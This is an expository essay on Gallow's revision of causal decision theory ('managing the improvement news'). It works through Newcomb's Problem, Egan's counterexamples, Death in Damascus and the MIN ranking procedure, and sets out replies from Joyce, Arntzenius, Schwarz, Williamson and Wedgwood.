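# Gallow's Revision of Causal Decision Theory: Managing the Improvement News, and the Replies

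## News value, utility and Egan's counterexamples

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose when the result depends partly on facts she does not know. Its two main schools agree that you should average the values of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, but disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) favours the act you would be gladdest to learn you had chosen, while causal decision theory (CDT) favours the act you expect to do the most good. Causalists take the dependence of an outcome's probability on your act to be "causal rather than merely evidential", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*.

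J. Dmitri Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) defends a revised version of causal decision theory (CDT). Gallow agrees with other causalists that it is irrational to choose an act merely because it is a sign of good fortune. But an act can also be a sign of how much good it will do compared with the alternatives, and Gallow thinks orthodox causalists are wrong to ignore this sign too. The revision responds to puzzle cases, including Andy Egan's well-known examples, in which orthodox CDT seems to recommend a disastrous act.

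### Two formulas

A state, written K, is a way things might be so far as they are outside the causal influence of your choice: what somebody predicted yesterday, for instance, or whether you have a certain disease. Write D(KA) for how good you would expect things to be if K held and you did A. The news value of A is then

D(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) · D(KA)

where the sum runs over all the states and Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given that you do A. This is how good you would expect things to be on learning that you did A, and EDT ranks acts by it. The utility of A is

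U(A) = Σ Pr(K) · D(KA)

and orthodox CDT ranks acts by that, using your probabilities as they stand when you choose.

The formulas differ only in that the first uses Pr(K | A) where the second uses Pr(K). Gallow explains the change by distinguishing two things you might learn from the fact that you did A. You might learn about A's effects, which both formulas take into account because D(KA) already averages over whatever A might bring about in state K. You might also learn about things that A is correlated with but can't affect, and this information enters only through Pr(K | A). Replacing that term with Pr(K) therefore removes only what the act indicates without causing. When your choice is no evidence about the state, the two terms are equal and the theories agree, as they do in most ordinary decisions.

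### Newcomb's Problem

The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's Problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In Gallow's version, you are on a game show with two doors. Door 1 has either $1,000,000 or nothing behind it, and door 2 has $10,000. You may open door 1 alone or open both, and you keep what you find. Before filming, the producers had bots analyse your social media accounts and predict your choice. The producers put the million behind door 1 if the bots predicted that you would open only that door, and left it empty if the bots predicted that you would open both. Whichever choice you make, the probability that the bots predicted it is 51%.

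| | Million behind door 1 | Nothing behind door 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open door 1 only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Open both doors | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

If you care about money in proportion to its amount, the news values are

D(one door) = 0.51 × 1,000,000 + 0.49 × 0 = 510,000

D(both doors) = 0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000

So EDT recommends leaving door 2 shut. It does this even when the bots are very weak predictors, as long as they are more than 50.5% reliable, the point at which the two news values are equal.

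Yet the table gives $10,000 more for both doors in each column. An act is *causally dominated* when it does worse than some one alternative in every state, and opening one door is causally dominated here. The utilities agree with the table. Let b be your *act probability* for opening both doors, that is, how likely you think it is that you will choose to open both. The probability of the million is then 0.51 − 0.02b, which gives

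U(one door) = 510,000 − 20,000b

U(both doors) = 520,000 − 20,000b

Both figures fall as you grow more confident that you will open both doors, since that confidence is bad news about door 1. The gap between them stays at $10,000 whatever b is, so orthodox CDT always recommends opening both doors.

Causalists say the evidentialist here follows what David Lewis called an irrational policy of "managing the news". Someone who leaves door 2 shut pays $10,000 for encouraging evidence about what the producers did before the show, but changes nothing behind door 1. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic form, had held that preferring an act is the same as preferring the news of it, because "you make the news". Gallow thinks Newcomb's Problem refutes this, but grants that many philosophers disagree. According to Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory*, lay intuitions about the problem are notoriously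 split, but most decision theorists have come to favour taking both prizes.

Some evidentialists reply that EDT, properly applied, also recommends opening both doors. Before you act, you can notice which way you are leaning (the "tickle"), and once you account for that, your choice may give you no further evidence about the prediction. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) quotes Ellery Eells as claiming that EDT gives correct advice to anyone who appropriately monitors their own deliberation. Gallow answers that you may lack introspective access to your beliefs and desires, that even with access you may not know how they will produce a choice, and that EDT also evaluates people who choose without reflecting and so have no tickle to consider.

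### Egan's two cases

In a 2005 draft of *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007, Egan accepts the case against EDT and then argues against CDT in the same way. His example against EDT is the Smoking Lesion. Susan knows that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because an underlying condition tends to cause both. She would enjoy smoking, and abstaining would do nothing for her health, so Egan thinks she should smoke. EDT recommends abstaining because smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. CDT gives the right recommendation because it ignores that evidence, but in Egan's own cases, ignoring such evidence leads the agent to choose badly.

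In the Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would far rather live with psychopaths than die. In the Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Things will go very well for her if she hits him and very badly if she misses, since Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. She has practised, her gun is accurate and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks she would very likely hit him if she were to shoot. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause people both to attempt murder and to aim badly when they shoot. Most people who shoot have the lesion, and most of them miss.

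Egan assigns a value of 10 to a hit, −10 to a miss and 0 to not shooting. Mary's probability that she would hit if she shot is above one half, so U(shoot) is positive and orthodox CDT recommends shooting. Her probability that she would hit *given that she shoots* is below one half, so D(shoot) is negative and EDT recommends not shooting. Mary can hold both opinions only while she is not too confident that she will shoot. Egan puts the limit on her confidence at one half, though the exact limit depends on how strongly shooting counts as evidence of a miss.

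The causalist James Joyce gives a version of the case with statistics, which Soares and Levinstein (2017) retell in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. One person in five has the lesion. Of those, eight in ten shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, one in ten shoots and always hits. A miss is now worth −30. So two in three shooters have the lesion. If Mary uses the lesion's rate in the whole population, shooting has a utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, while its news value is about −17.

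The two stories share one structure:

| | Psychopath Button | Murder Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Risky act | Pressing | Shooting |
| It pays if | Paul is not a psychopath | Mary would hit |
| It backfires if | Paul is a psychopath | Mary would miss |
| Choosing it is evidence that | Paul is a psychopath | Mary has the lesion and would miss |
| Safe act, worth the same either way | Not pressing | Not shooting |

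In each case, the risky act looks good given the agent's present opinions and bad given the opinions she would have if she learned she had chosen it. The act does not cause the state that makes it a bad choice. Pressing the button does not make anyone a psychopath, and opening both doors does not empty either of them.

Egan gives the button no payoffs, but illustrative ones make the comparison exact. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are, and that refraining is worth 0 in both states. Suppose too that the chance that you are a psychopath is 90% if you press and 5% if you refrain. Let p be your act probability for pressing. Your present probability of being a psychopath is then 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.85p, and

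U(press) = 10 − 100 × (0.05 + 0.85p) = 5 − 85p

U(refrain) = 0

Orthodox CDT therefore recommends pressing whenever p is below 1/17, or about 6%. For someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that she will press, the utility of pressing is 4.15, so according to orthodox CDT she ought to press. EDT recommends refraining whatever p is, because D(press) is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−90) = −80, which is less than 0.

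Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Paul to press or for Mary to shoot. He argues that, with two options and payoffs like these, you should not take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He admits that some people lack the intuition about Mary, but reports that nearly everyone has it about Paul, and he needs only one good counterexample. He compares both agents to someone who believes an infallible oracle's prophecy that a rabid dog will bite her. It makes sense for her to get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, but not to poison the neighbours' dogs in the hope of escaping the bite, because she already knows that plan will fail.

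### Instability and the causalist's reply

Dominance cannot settle Paul's choice as it did the choice on the game show, because pressing does better in one state and refraining in the other, so neither act is causally dominated. A second test is whether an act is *causally ratifiable*, meaning that, having chosen it, you expect it to do at least as well as any alternative would. Opening both doors passes this test because, on learning that you have done it, you expect door 1 to be empty but still expect to be $10,000 better off than you would have been with one door.

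In the button case, neither act is ratifiable. If you press, you expect that refraining would have been better by 80. If you refrain, you become 95% confident that you are not a psychopath, and you expect that pressing would have been better by 5. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts would therefore forbid both, including refraining, which Egan finds obviously right.

Some causalists use this instability to deny that their theory recommends pressing. In *CDT for reflective agents*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if pressing were rational, and you knew yourself to be rational, you would expect to press, and you could then hardly stay confident that you were not a psychopath. Pressing looks worse as you lean towards it and better as you lean away. Schwarz concludes that you should end up undecided, at the point where the two acts have equal utility. On the figures above, that point is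 p = 1/17, where you think it 10% likely that you are a psychopath and pressing is worth 0. Theories on which you revise your act probabilities as you deliberate until they settle are called deliberational CDT.

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, argues that causalists must still press the button. He adds a second button that does the same thing for a small fee, but that psychopaths are no more likely than others to press. Anyone confident of not being a psychopath should press this second button rather than do nothing. A causalist choosing between the two buttons must take the free one, because it is cheaper in every state. Ahmed infers that pressing the free button must be better than doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the free button depends on the alternative. If the alternative is the button with the fee, a causalist expects to press the free one, so she expects to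 be a psychopath and values pressing it at −90. If the alternative is doing nothing, she ends up undecided and values pressing it at 0. This reply blocks Ahmed's inference only if she revises her act probabilities before choosing. Orthodox CDT uses the initial probabilities, so it still recommends pressing to anyone who starts below the threshold.

One can accept that verdict and deny that it counts against CDT. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), Ahmed argues that Egan's cases refute CDT only if the familiar Newcomb cases already do, and so add nothing to the case against it. Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* also defends the theory, taking the Murder Lesion as representative of the supposed counterexamples. Ahmed's parity claim faces a difficulty, because the two kinds of case differ in the very respect that persuaded people to open both doors. In Newcomb's case,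 opening both doors is better in every state and still looks better after you have chosen it, whereas pressing the button has neither advantage.

Deliberational CDT does better here than orthodox CDT, since an agent who follows it stays fairly confident that she will not press. But it does not single out refraining, which is what Egan wants a theory to do. *Tournament Decision Theory* makes the same complaint about a similar case, in which exactly one of two options seems permissible but the deliberational theory recommends only a division of confidence between them. EDT and Gallow's revision both single out refraining, but EDT also leaves $10,000 behind on the game show. Egan rejected both EDT and CDT and wrote that he wished he had another theory to offer.

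## Improvement news in a choice between two acts

On the game show, learning that you have opened both doors is bad news about door 1, but it has no bearing on how much you gain by also opening door 2. In Paul's case, learning that he has pressed the button is bad news about a fact he cannot change, and that fact determines whether he would have done better not to press it. Gallow builds his theory on this difference. Choosing an act can give you news that your circumstances are already good, and it can also give you news that the act will improve them. He thinks only the second kind of news is a reason to choose the act.

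News about your surroundings and improvement news are both evidence about the state K, which your choice does not influence, so the distinction is not between facts outside your control and the effects of what you do. News about your surroundings bears on how good things are in total, while improvement news bears on the difference between what the two acts would achieve.

### The two-act rule

Write U_B(A) for the utility you would assign to A on learning that you had done B:

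U_B(A) = Σ Pr(K | B) · D(KA)

The news value D(A) is then U_A(A), and EDT compares U_A(A) with U_B(B). Gallow subtracts the value of the alternative before he makes the comparison:

I_A(A,B) = U_A(A) − U_A(B) = Σ Pr(K | A) · [D(KA) − D(KB)]

This is how much better than B you would expect A to do, on learning that you had done A. The rule for two acts compares this figure with its counterpart for B:

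N(A,B) = I_A(A,B) − I_B(B,A)

You have reason to prefer A if N(A,B) is positive, to prefer B if it is negative, and to be indifferent if it is zero. David Barnett defends the same rule for choices between two acts.

Ranking two acts by U(A) − U(B) with your present probabilities is equivalent to following orthodox CDT. Gallow's revision is to calculate the difference with the probabilities you would have after choosing. The subtraction still matters, because it removes whatever a state supplies regardless of your choice, which Gallow calls "the provisions of nature". Such goods appear in both D(KA) and D(KB) and cancel, as the million does on the game show. Opening both doors has improvement news of 10,000 and opening one has −10,000, so N(both doors, one door) is 20,000 however reliable the bots are, and you should open both.

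### Death and cake in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, which Gallow adapts from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you must travel to either Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted your choice and is waiting in the city he predicted. He cannot learn where you go, so you live if you choose the other city. He predicts well but tends to guess Damascus. The probability that he is waiting in the city you choose is 90% if you go to Damascus and 60% if you go to Aleppo. Living is worth 10 and dying 0.

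Suppose you learn that you have gone to Aleppo. Your chance of living is 40%, so the trip is worth 4, and you expect that Damascus would have been worth 6. Aleppo's improvement news is −2. If you learn instead that you have gone to Damascus, the trip is worth 1 and you expect that Aleppo would have been worth 9, so Damascus's improvement news is −8. Whichever city you choose, you expect that the other would have been better, but by much less if you choose Aleppo. N(Aleppo, Damascus) is −2 − (−8) = 6, so you should go to Aleppo.

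Cake in Damascus keeps the probabilities and reverses the payoffs. Your fairy godmother has left cake in the city she predicted you would choose. Whichever city you choose, you will expect it to be the better one, by 2 if you go to Aleppo (6 against 4) and by 8 if you go to Damascus (9 against 1). You should go to Damascus.

| | Death in Damascus | Cake in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| U(Aleppo), if a is your act probability for Aleppo | 9 − 5a | 1 + 5a |
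| U(Damascus) | 1 + 5a | 9 − 5a |
| Improvement news of Aleppo | −2 | 2 |
| Improvement news of Damascus | −8 | 8 |
| Two-act rule | Aleppo | Damascus |

Causal ratifiability would not help here, because neither act is ratifiable when Death is waiting and both are when cake is waiting. The two-act rule can still rank them because it measures how much better or worse each act is than its alternative.

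EDT gives the same two answers, but it disagrees with the two-act rule once a gift is added to the cake story. Suppose the godmother also paid a gift worth 10 into your bank account if she predicted Aleppo, and you keep it wherever you go. The gift adds 6 to the news value of Aleppo and 1 to that of Damascus, so EDT now favours Aleppo by 12 to 10. The improvement news stays at 2 for Aleppo and 8 for Damascus because neither journey affects the gift, so the two-act rule still favours Damascus.

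### The verdicts on Egan's cases

Gallow doesn't work through the Psychopath Button or the Murder Lesion, and he cites Egan only in a footnote on decisions similar to Death in Damascus. But his rule is easy to apply to both cases. With the illustrative figures used earlier for the button, the improvement news is −80 for pressing and −5 for refraining, so N(refrain, press) is 75 and the rule recommends refraining.

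In Joyce's statistics for the Murder Lesion, two in three of those who shoot have the lesion, compared with one in nineteen of those who do not. A hit is worth 10 and a miss −30. If Mary shoots, she expects to do about 16.7 worse than if she had held her fire. If she holds her fire, she expects to do about 7.9 worse than if she had shot. Under the rule, she should not shoot, by a margin of about 8.8.

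That verdict depends on the payoffs. If the statistics stay the same but a miss has a payoff of only −10, as in Egan's own version, shooting has improvement news of about −3.3 and holding fire about −8.9, so the rule recommends that Mary shoot. EDT still recommends that she not shoot, because the news value of shooting is about −3.3 and that of not shooting is 0. The two-act rule therefore does not deliver Egan's answer in every story with this structure. It favours the safe act only when the risky one would leave you with the larger expected shortfall. The button case meets that condition easily, because on the probabilities used here dying need only be about 1.1 times as bad as a world without psychopaths would be good, and for Paul it is far worse than that. Mary's case is closer, and it is the one on which Egan admits that intuitions differ.

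### Agreement with CDT at an even split

Gallow points out that an act's utility is an average of the utilities you would assign to it after each possible choice, weighted by your act probabilities. With two acts,

U(A) = Pr(A) · U_A(A) + Pr(B) · U_B(A)

The definition of N(A,B), written out and rearranged, is

N(A,B) = [U_A(A) + U_B(A)] − [U_A(B) + U_B(B)]

When both act probabilities are one half, the first bracket equals 2U(A) and the second equals 2U(B), so N(A,B) is twice the value of U(A) − U(B) at these probabilities. In Death in Damascus, Aleppo then has a utility of 6.5 and Damascus 3.5, a difference of 3, which is half of 6. In the button case, pressing has a utility of 5 − 42.5 = −37.5, which is half of −75.

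In any choice between two acts, then, Gallow's rule agrees with what orthodox CDT would recommend if you thought yourself equally likely to do either. Your actual act probabilities don't affect N, which is the same even if you are 99% sure that you will refrain from pressing. For two acts, Gallow and the orthodox causalist disagree only about whether those probabilities should make a difference.

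### Two arguments against relying on act probabilities

One of Gallow's arguments is that orthodox CDT's recommendations are unstable. Suppose you start from an even split in Death in Damascus. CDT recommends Aleppo. Once you have decided on Aleppo, its utility drops to 4 and Damascus's rises to 6, so CDT recommends Damascus. If you switch, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 9, so CDT recommends Aleppo again. Gallow is most disturbed that you could have foreseen all of this. You knew beforehand that going to Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, yet CDT takes this evidence into account only after you decide. He holds that a theory of rational choice should use all the relevant information it can before it recommends anything.

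A causalist can answer that orthodox CDT does use this information. By the averaging formula above, the utility of Aleppo already reflects what you would learn from each choice about where Death is. Your decision changes only the weights. So foreseeability alone does not show that CDT ignores evidence, and Gallow needs a further reason why the weights should not matter.

In Cake in Damascus, orthodox CDT recommends Aleppo if you start out more than 80% confident that you will go there, and Damascus if you are less confident. This may be right if an initial leaning towards Aleppo is a sign that your godmother left the cake there because she predicted you would go. Gallow replies, much as he did to the evidentialists who appeal to a tickle, that the leaning need not be such a sign. A committed evidentialist goes to Damascus however confident she was of going to Aleppo, so her initial confidence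 is no evidence of what was predicted or where the cake is. Yet if that confidence was above 80%, her choice is irrational according to orthodox CDT.

Gallow also argues from a principle about sequences of acts. If you can and may do one thing now, and having done it you may then do another, it seems that you may now do the first and then the second. You can raise your confidence that you will go to Damascus by forming the intention to go, and Gallow holds that only norms of belief govern that confidence. He quotes Joyce, a committed causalist, as saying that a deliberating agent can adjust her probabilities for her own acts "at will". CDT permits going to Damascus once you have made the adjustment, but beforehand it forbids the sequence of adjusting and then going, even though it permits each step. The weak point is the claim that you may form the intention. Forming an intention is also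 something you do, and a causalist can say that practical reason forbids intending to go to Damascus while Aleppo has the higher utility.

The two-act rule avoids the instability because N contains no act probabilities. After you decide on Aleppo, you expect that Damascus would have been better by 2, so you regret your choice. But N(Aleppo, Damascus) is still 6, so the rule still recommends Aleppo. This stability requires your conditional probabilities to stay constant while you deliberate and to remain defined when you are certain what you will do. Arntzenius (2007) states these conditions for EDT in *No Regrets*, and they also apply to N, which uses the same conditional probabilities.

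### Joyce and Arntzenius on deliberation and regret

Joyce replied to Egan in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). He accepts that you should take in all the freely available evidence about what your acts would cause, but rejects the premise that CDT's advice applies before you have done so. Because your own leanings are part of that evidence, he adopts a form of deliberational CDT. In Death in Damascus, your act probabilities settle when you are 80% confident of going to Aleppo. You then think Death is equally likely to be in either city, both trips have a utility of 5, and you may pick either. You know you will regret whichever you pick, but Joyce thinks a rational person can knowingly choose an act she will regret.

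Gallow can object that this permits too much. It allows you to go to Damascus, where you would have a 90% chance of meeting Death, as freely as to Aleppo, where the chance would be 60%. Joyce would answer that neither figure reflects your evidence when you pick, which puts the chance at 50% for both cities. They therefore disagree about whether to judge an act by your settled probabilities or by the probabilities you would have on learning that you had done it. Joyce's method also has a problem in the cake case. Deliberation leads you to Aleppo if you start above 80% and to Damascus if you start below, so your choice again depends on your initial act probabilities. And someone who chooses without reflecting never reaches a settled state, though a theory of rational choice should be able to evaluate her too.

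Arntzenius takes regret more seriously. He adopts what he calls Piaf's maxim, after the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", which says that if you are rational, you should never be able to predict that you will regret your own choice. He supports it by imagining a friend who shares your values and initial opinions, then learns something that she may not tell you. You should follow any advice she gives you about how to act, and your better-informed future self is like such a friend. EDT violates the maxim in Newcomb's Problem. An evidentialist who leaves the second prize behind knows that, whatever she learned about the hidden contents, she would then prefer taking both prizes. CDT satisfies the maxim there but violates it in the button case. In Arntzenius's version, the utility of pressing falls from 8.9 at the start to −89 once the agent is sure that he will press (the paper prints −80,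 an arithmetical slip).

So he agrees with Gallow that foreseeable instability is a problem for orthodox CDT, even though he has no strong intuition that pressing is wrong and thinks the case is not very different from Newcomb's. Gallow can answer that the improvement news differs between the two cases, because opening both doors keeps its advantage whichever choice you make, while pressing does not.

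Arntzenius gives up the premise that decision theory must specify which acts are rational. In his view, it specifies how confident you should be, at the end of deliberation, that you will do each of them. He concedes that this is odd, but prefers it to handing the choice to a chance device, because people rarely have one, and having one would give them a different decision to make. By a theorem of Brouwer's, at least one settled state exists under mild assumptions. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's version instead.

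Schwarz reports a different complaint from Ahmed, who asks how you can be 90% confident that you will refrain, while perfectly indifferent between pressing and refraining, without having given up your agency. Schwarz replies that someone choosing between two equally good stacks of hay can settle on one and be confident of taking it while remaining indifferent. He also suggests that in unstable cases some process below the level of reasons determines the final choice, so that you fully control your state of indecision but control your movements only probabilistically. This may well describe what happens to such a person, but Paul wants to know whether to press the button, and an account of how confident he should be doesn't settle that.

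When there are several settled states, Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational person is in one with the highest utility, and Schwarz also prefers to allow only the best ones. This handles the plain cake case by selecting Damascus, since being sure of Damascus has a utility of 9, being sure of Aleppo 6 and being undecided 5. But the utility of being sure of an act is that act's news value. With the gift in the bank account, being sure of Aleppo is worth 12, while the other two settled states are worth 10 each. The added condition then selects Aleppo because of a gift that neither journey affects, and Gallow can say that this is managing the wrong news again.

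### Williamson and the appeal to risk aversion

Timothy Luke Williamson's *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2021) defends CDT by appealing to risk aversion. It denies that our reluctance to press must be a response to what pressing would reveal. A cautious person might refrain simply because pressing risks death and refraining risks nothing. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues similarly about unstable decisions that include a safe option. In these decisions, CDT recommends the risky option only if we assume that the agent is risk-neutral. Causalists can therefore adopt a risk-averse CDT, or call risk aversion irrational and dismiss the intuition along with it.

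Modest risk aversion is enough to change the verdict on the button. In Lara Buchak's model of risk aversion, the better outcome gets less weight than its probability, for instance the square of that probability. The person who thinks there is a 1% chance that she will press is 94.15% confident that she is not a psychopath, and pressing has an ordinary utility of 4.15 for her. Squaring 0.9415 gives a weight of about 0.886 to the good outcome and leaves 0.114 for death, which lowers the value of pressing to about −1.4, so she should refrain.

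Ahmed's second button counts against this explanation. It costs a small fee, but pressing it is no sign of psychopathy. Schwarz thinks everyone can agree that you should press it if it is the only button available. But someone with the same 94.15% confidence faces almost the same gamble with either button, and with a fee of 1, the same weighting gives the second button a value of about −2.4. Caution strong enough to stop her from pressing the first button would therefore also stop her from pressing the second. The two-act rule does distinguish the buttons. Pressing the second reveals nothing about who she is, so its improvement news is its expected advantage, which is positive.

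Risk aversion also doesn't help in Death in Damascus, where neither option is safe. Each trip ends in either life or death, so a risk-averse traveller prefers whichever city gives her the better chance of living, just as a risk-neutral traveller does. Her preference still reverses when her confidence that she will go to Aleppo passes 80%.

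## Ranking three or more acts

The sign of N settles the comparison between two acts, but three acts require three pairwise comparisons, and their results can conflict. Gallow shows this with a case he calls Improvement Cycle.

You must choose one of three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor has filled one of them. If she predicted P, she put $50 in R. If she predicted Q, she put $150 in P. If she predicted R, she put $100 in Q. Whichever box you choose, there is an 80% chance that she predicted it and a 10% chance that she predicted each of the others. The boxes are then worth these amounts on average:

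| On learning that you chose | P is worth | Q is worth | R is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $15 | $10 | $40 |
| Q | $120 | $10 | $5 |
| R | $15 | $80 | $5 |

If you choose P, you expect to do 5 better than you would have done with Q. If you choose Q, you expect to do 110 worse than you would have done with P. So N(P,Q), the amount by which P's improvement news exceeds Q's, is 5 − (−110) = 115. Similarly, N(Q,R) is 5 − (−75) = 80 and N(R,P) is −10 − (−25) = 15. So you have reason to prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

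Gallow thinks having all three preferences is irrational, and he suspects it is impossible. Someone who prefers P to Q and Q to R is disposed to trade R for Q and Q for P. Making both trades amounts to trading R for P, and if she knows this, she will have no firm disposition to trade P back for R.

### The procedure

Gallow's solution is to act on the strongest reasons first. His full procedure, managing the improvement news (MIN), has four steps:

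1. For each pair of acts, write down a preference for the one with the better improvement news, and give it the strength N. If N is zero, write down indifference.
2. Order the entries from strongest to weakest.
3. Work down the list, striking any entry that would complete a cycle with the entries you have kept above it.
4. Add whatever the surviving entries imply. If you prefer A to B, and you prefer B to C or are indifferent between them, then you prefer A to C.

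In Improvement Cycle, you keep the preferences for P over Q (115) and Q over R (80). Preferring R to P (15) would complete a cycle, so you discard that preference. You then rank P first, Q second and R third, so you should choose P.

Gallow took the procedure from a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Tideman's rule orders the head-to-head results by the size of the majority, and discards those with the smallest majorities when the results form a cycle. Gallow uses N instead of the size of the majority. The two-act rule uses only the sign of N, but with three or more acts MIN also requires the assumption that the sizes of N are comparable between pairs, so that a reason of 115 for preferring P to Q can outrank a reason of 15 for preferring R to P.

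Ties need separate treatment. Suppose the predictor leaves $100 in every case instead of $50, $150 or $100. Each of the three reasons now has a strength of 70, so you could list them in any of six orders. The procedure strikes the last entry, so any of the boxes could end up at the top, depending on the order you choose. To keep that arbitrary choice from deciding the matter, Gallow runs the procedure on every admissible order and permits each act that ends up at the top in at least one of them, which here means all three boxes.

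An order is admissible if it could come from someone with arbitrary but consistent favourites among the acts. If A and B both beat C by the same margin, A's win goes above B's exactly when A is the favourite of the two. If both lose to C by the same margin, the favourite's loss goes lower, where you are more likely to strike it. A further condition keeps the treatment of indifferences consistent. You rank the acts that are not permitted by removing the permitted ones and running the procedure again on the rest.

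### Assuming equal confidence in every act

Since the two-act rule agrees with orthodox CDT when the agent is equally confident in both acts, a simpler way to extend it would be to assume equal confidence in every act on the menu and choose the act with the highest utility. This is equivalent to scoring each act by the sum of the utilities it would have if the agent learned of each possible choice in turn. Podgorski considers this proposal in *Tournament Decision Theory*, under the name Sum Theory, and rejects it.

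Podgorski's counterexample is a version of Death in Damascus with an almost infallible Death, in which you would rather die in Aleppo, among your family, than in Damascus. Staying in Aleppo is worth 100 if Death is there and 1,100 if he is not. Going to Damascus is worth 0 if he is there and 1,000 if he is not. The two-act rule favours Aleppo by 200. The third option is Babylon, where Death's sadistic brother is certain to torture and kill you, which is worth −500. If Death predicts that you will go to Babylon, he leaves you to his brother and goes to Aleppo. Adding up the utilities across the three predictions gives Aleppo 100 + 1,100 + 100 = 1,300 and Damascus 1,000 + 0 + 1,000 = 2,000, so an option that nobody would take changes the recommendation to Damascus. Under MIN, Babylon loses to both cities and Aleppo still beats Damascus, so you should stay in Aleppo.

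Gallow's Frustrator example causes trouble for orthodox CDT whatever your act probabilities are. You choose one of three boxes, and box C always holds $40. If the Frustrator predicted that you would choose box A, she put $100 in B and nothing in A. If she predicted B, she did the reverse. If she predicted C, she put $40 in each of A and B. Her predictions are 80% reliable, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two boxes.

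| On learning that you chose | A is worth | B is worth | C is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $14 | $84 | $40 |
| B | $84 | $14 | $40 |
| C | $42 | $42 | $40 |

If you choose A, you expect to do 26 worse than with C. If you choose C, you expect to do 2 worse than with A. So C beats A by 24, and by symmetry it beats B by 24. A and B tie, and MIN recommends C.

Let a and b be your act probabilities for A and B. Then U(A) is 42 − 28a + 42b and U(B) is 42 − 28b + 42a, while U(C) is always 40. The less likely of A and B has a utility above 42, and if they are equally likely, both have a utility of at least 42, so C never comes first. But if A and C were the only options and you thought them equally likely, A would have a utility of 28 and orthodox CDT would recommend C. The same is true of B and C.

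Deliberational CDT doesn't recommend C either. Your act probabilities settle at one half for A and one half for B, where each has a utility of 49. A causalist can say that you should pick either A or B because 49 is more than 40. But people who pick A or B average $14, and you know this before you choose. As in Death in Damascus, the dispute is about which probabilities to use when judging an act.

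Box C is what voting theorists call a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who would beat each of the others head to head. Gallow proves that MIN always ranks such an act first. You have reason to prefer it to every alternative and no reason to prefer any alternative to it, so no cycle can include it and you never discard a preference in its favour. For the same reason, MIN always ranks last an act that loses to every other.

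### Five roads to Aleppo

Gallow also requires a theory to be *independent of clones*. One act is a clone of another if both have the same value in every state and choosing either gives you the same evidence about which state obtains. Adding a clone should not change how you rank the other acts.

In Cake in Damascus, orthodox CDT recommends Aleppo only if you are more than 80% confident of going there. If there is one road to each city and you are equally confident of taking either, it therefore recommends Damascus. Suppose instead that there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and still only one to Damascus. If you are equally confident of taking each road, you are 83% confident of going to Aleppo. Each Aleppo road has a utility of about 5.2, compared with 4.8 for the Damascus road, so orthodox CDT recommends Aleppo. Under MIN, the Damascus road beats each Aleppo road by 6, as it did when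 there was only one road to Aleppo, and the Aleppo roads tie with each other.

A causalist may deny that extra roads should make you more confident of going to Aleppo. If you split your old probability for Aleppo among the five roads, your probability for Damascus stays the same, and so does CDT's advice. Gallow anticipates a different objection, that a genuine clone must start with the same probability as the original. Suppose you begin with a probability of 5/11 for Aleppo and add one clone that also has 5/11. Damascus is left with 1/11, and orthodox CDT's advice again switches to Aleppo. This example doesn't answer a causalist who splits the old probability, but orthodox CDT has no rule requiring the split. MIN needs no such rule, because it doesn't use act probabilities. It does need the restriction on ties. Gallow reports that without it, adding clones can change MIN's advice in a complicated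 case with seven acts.

### Barnett and Wedgwood

David Barnett, who accepts the two-act rule, calls his account graded ratifiability. Gallow and Podgorski both cite it as an unpublished manuscript but describe it differently. According to Gallow, Barnett's theory consists entirely of pairwise comparisons, so that in Improvement Cycle you should prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. According to Podgorski, Barnett doesn't try to say what you ought to do, because of the difficulties a third option creates. The two descriptions are compatible if Barnett's theory covers only preferences between pairs, since those preferences don't by themselves determine which box to take in Improvement Cycle.

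Ralph Wedgwood gives each act a single score instead. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), starts from the wizard Gandalf's remark in *The Lord of the Rings* that we need only decide what to do with the time given to us. He takes this to mean that when you choose, it doesn't matter whether you are in a nice state or a nasty one. Bassett (2015), in *A critique of benchmark theory*, states the principle as a rule that we should judge an act in a given state only against the other acts in that state. Wedgwood therefore sets a benchmark b(K) for each state and measures the act against it:

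Σ Pr(K | A) · [D(KA) − b(K)]

If the benchmark is the average value of the available acts, the scores of two acts differ by half of N when they are the only options, so the theory agrees with the two-act rule. With more than two acts, the benchmark also depends on everything else you could do, including acts you would never consider.

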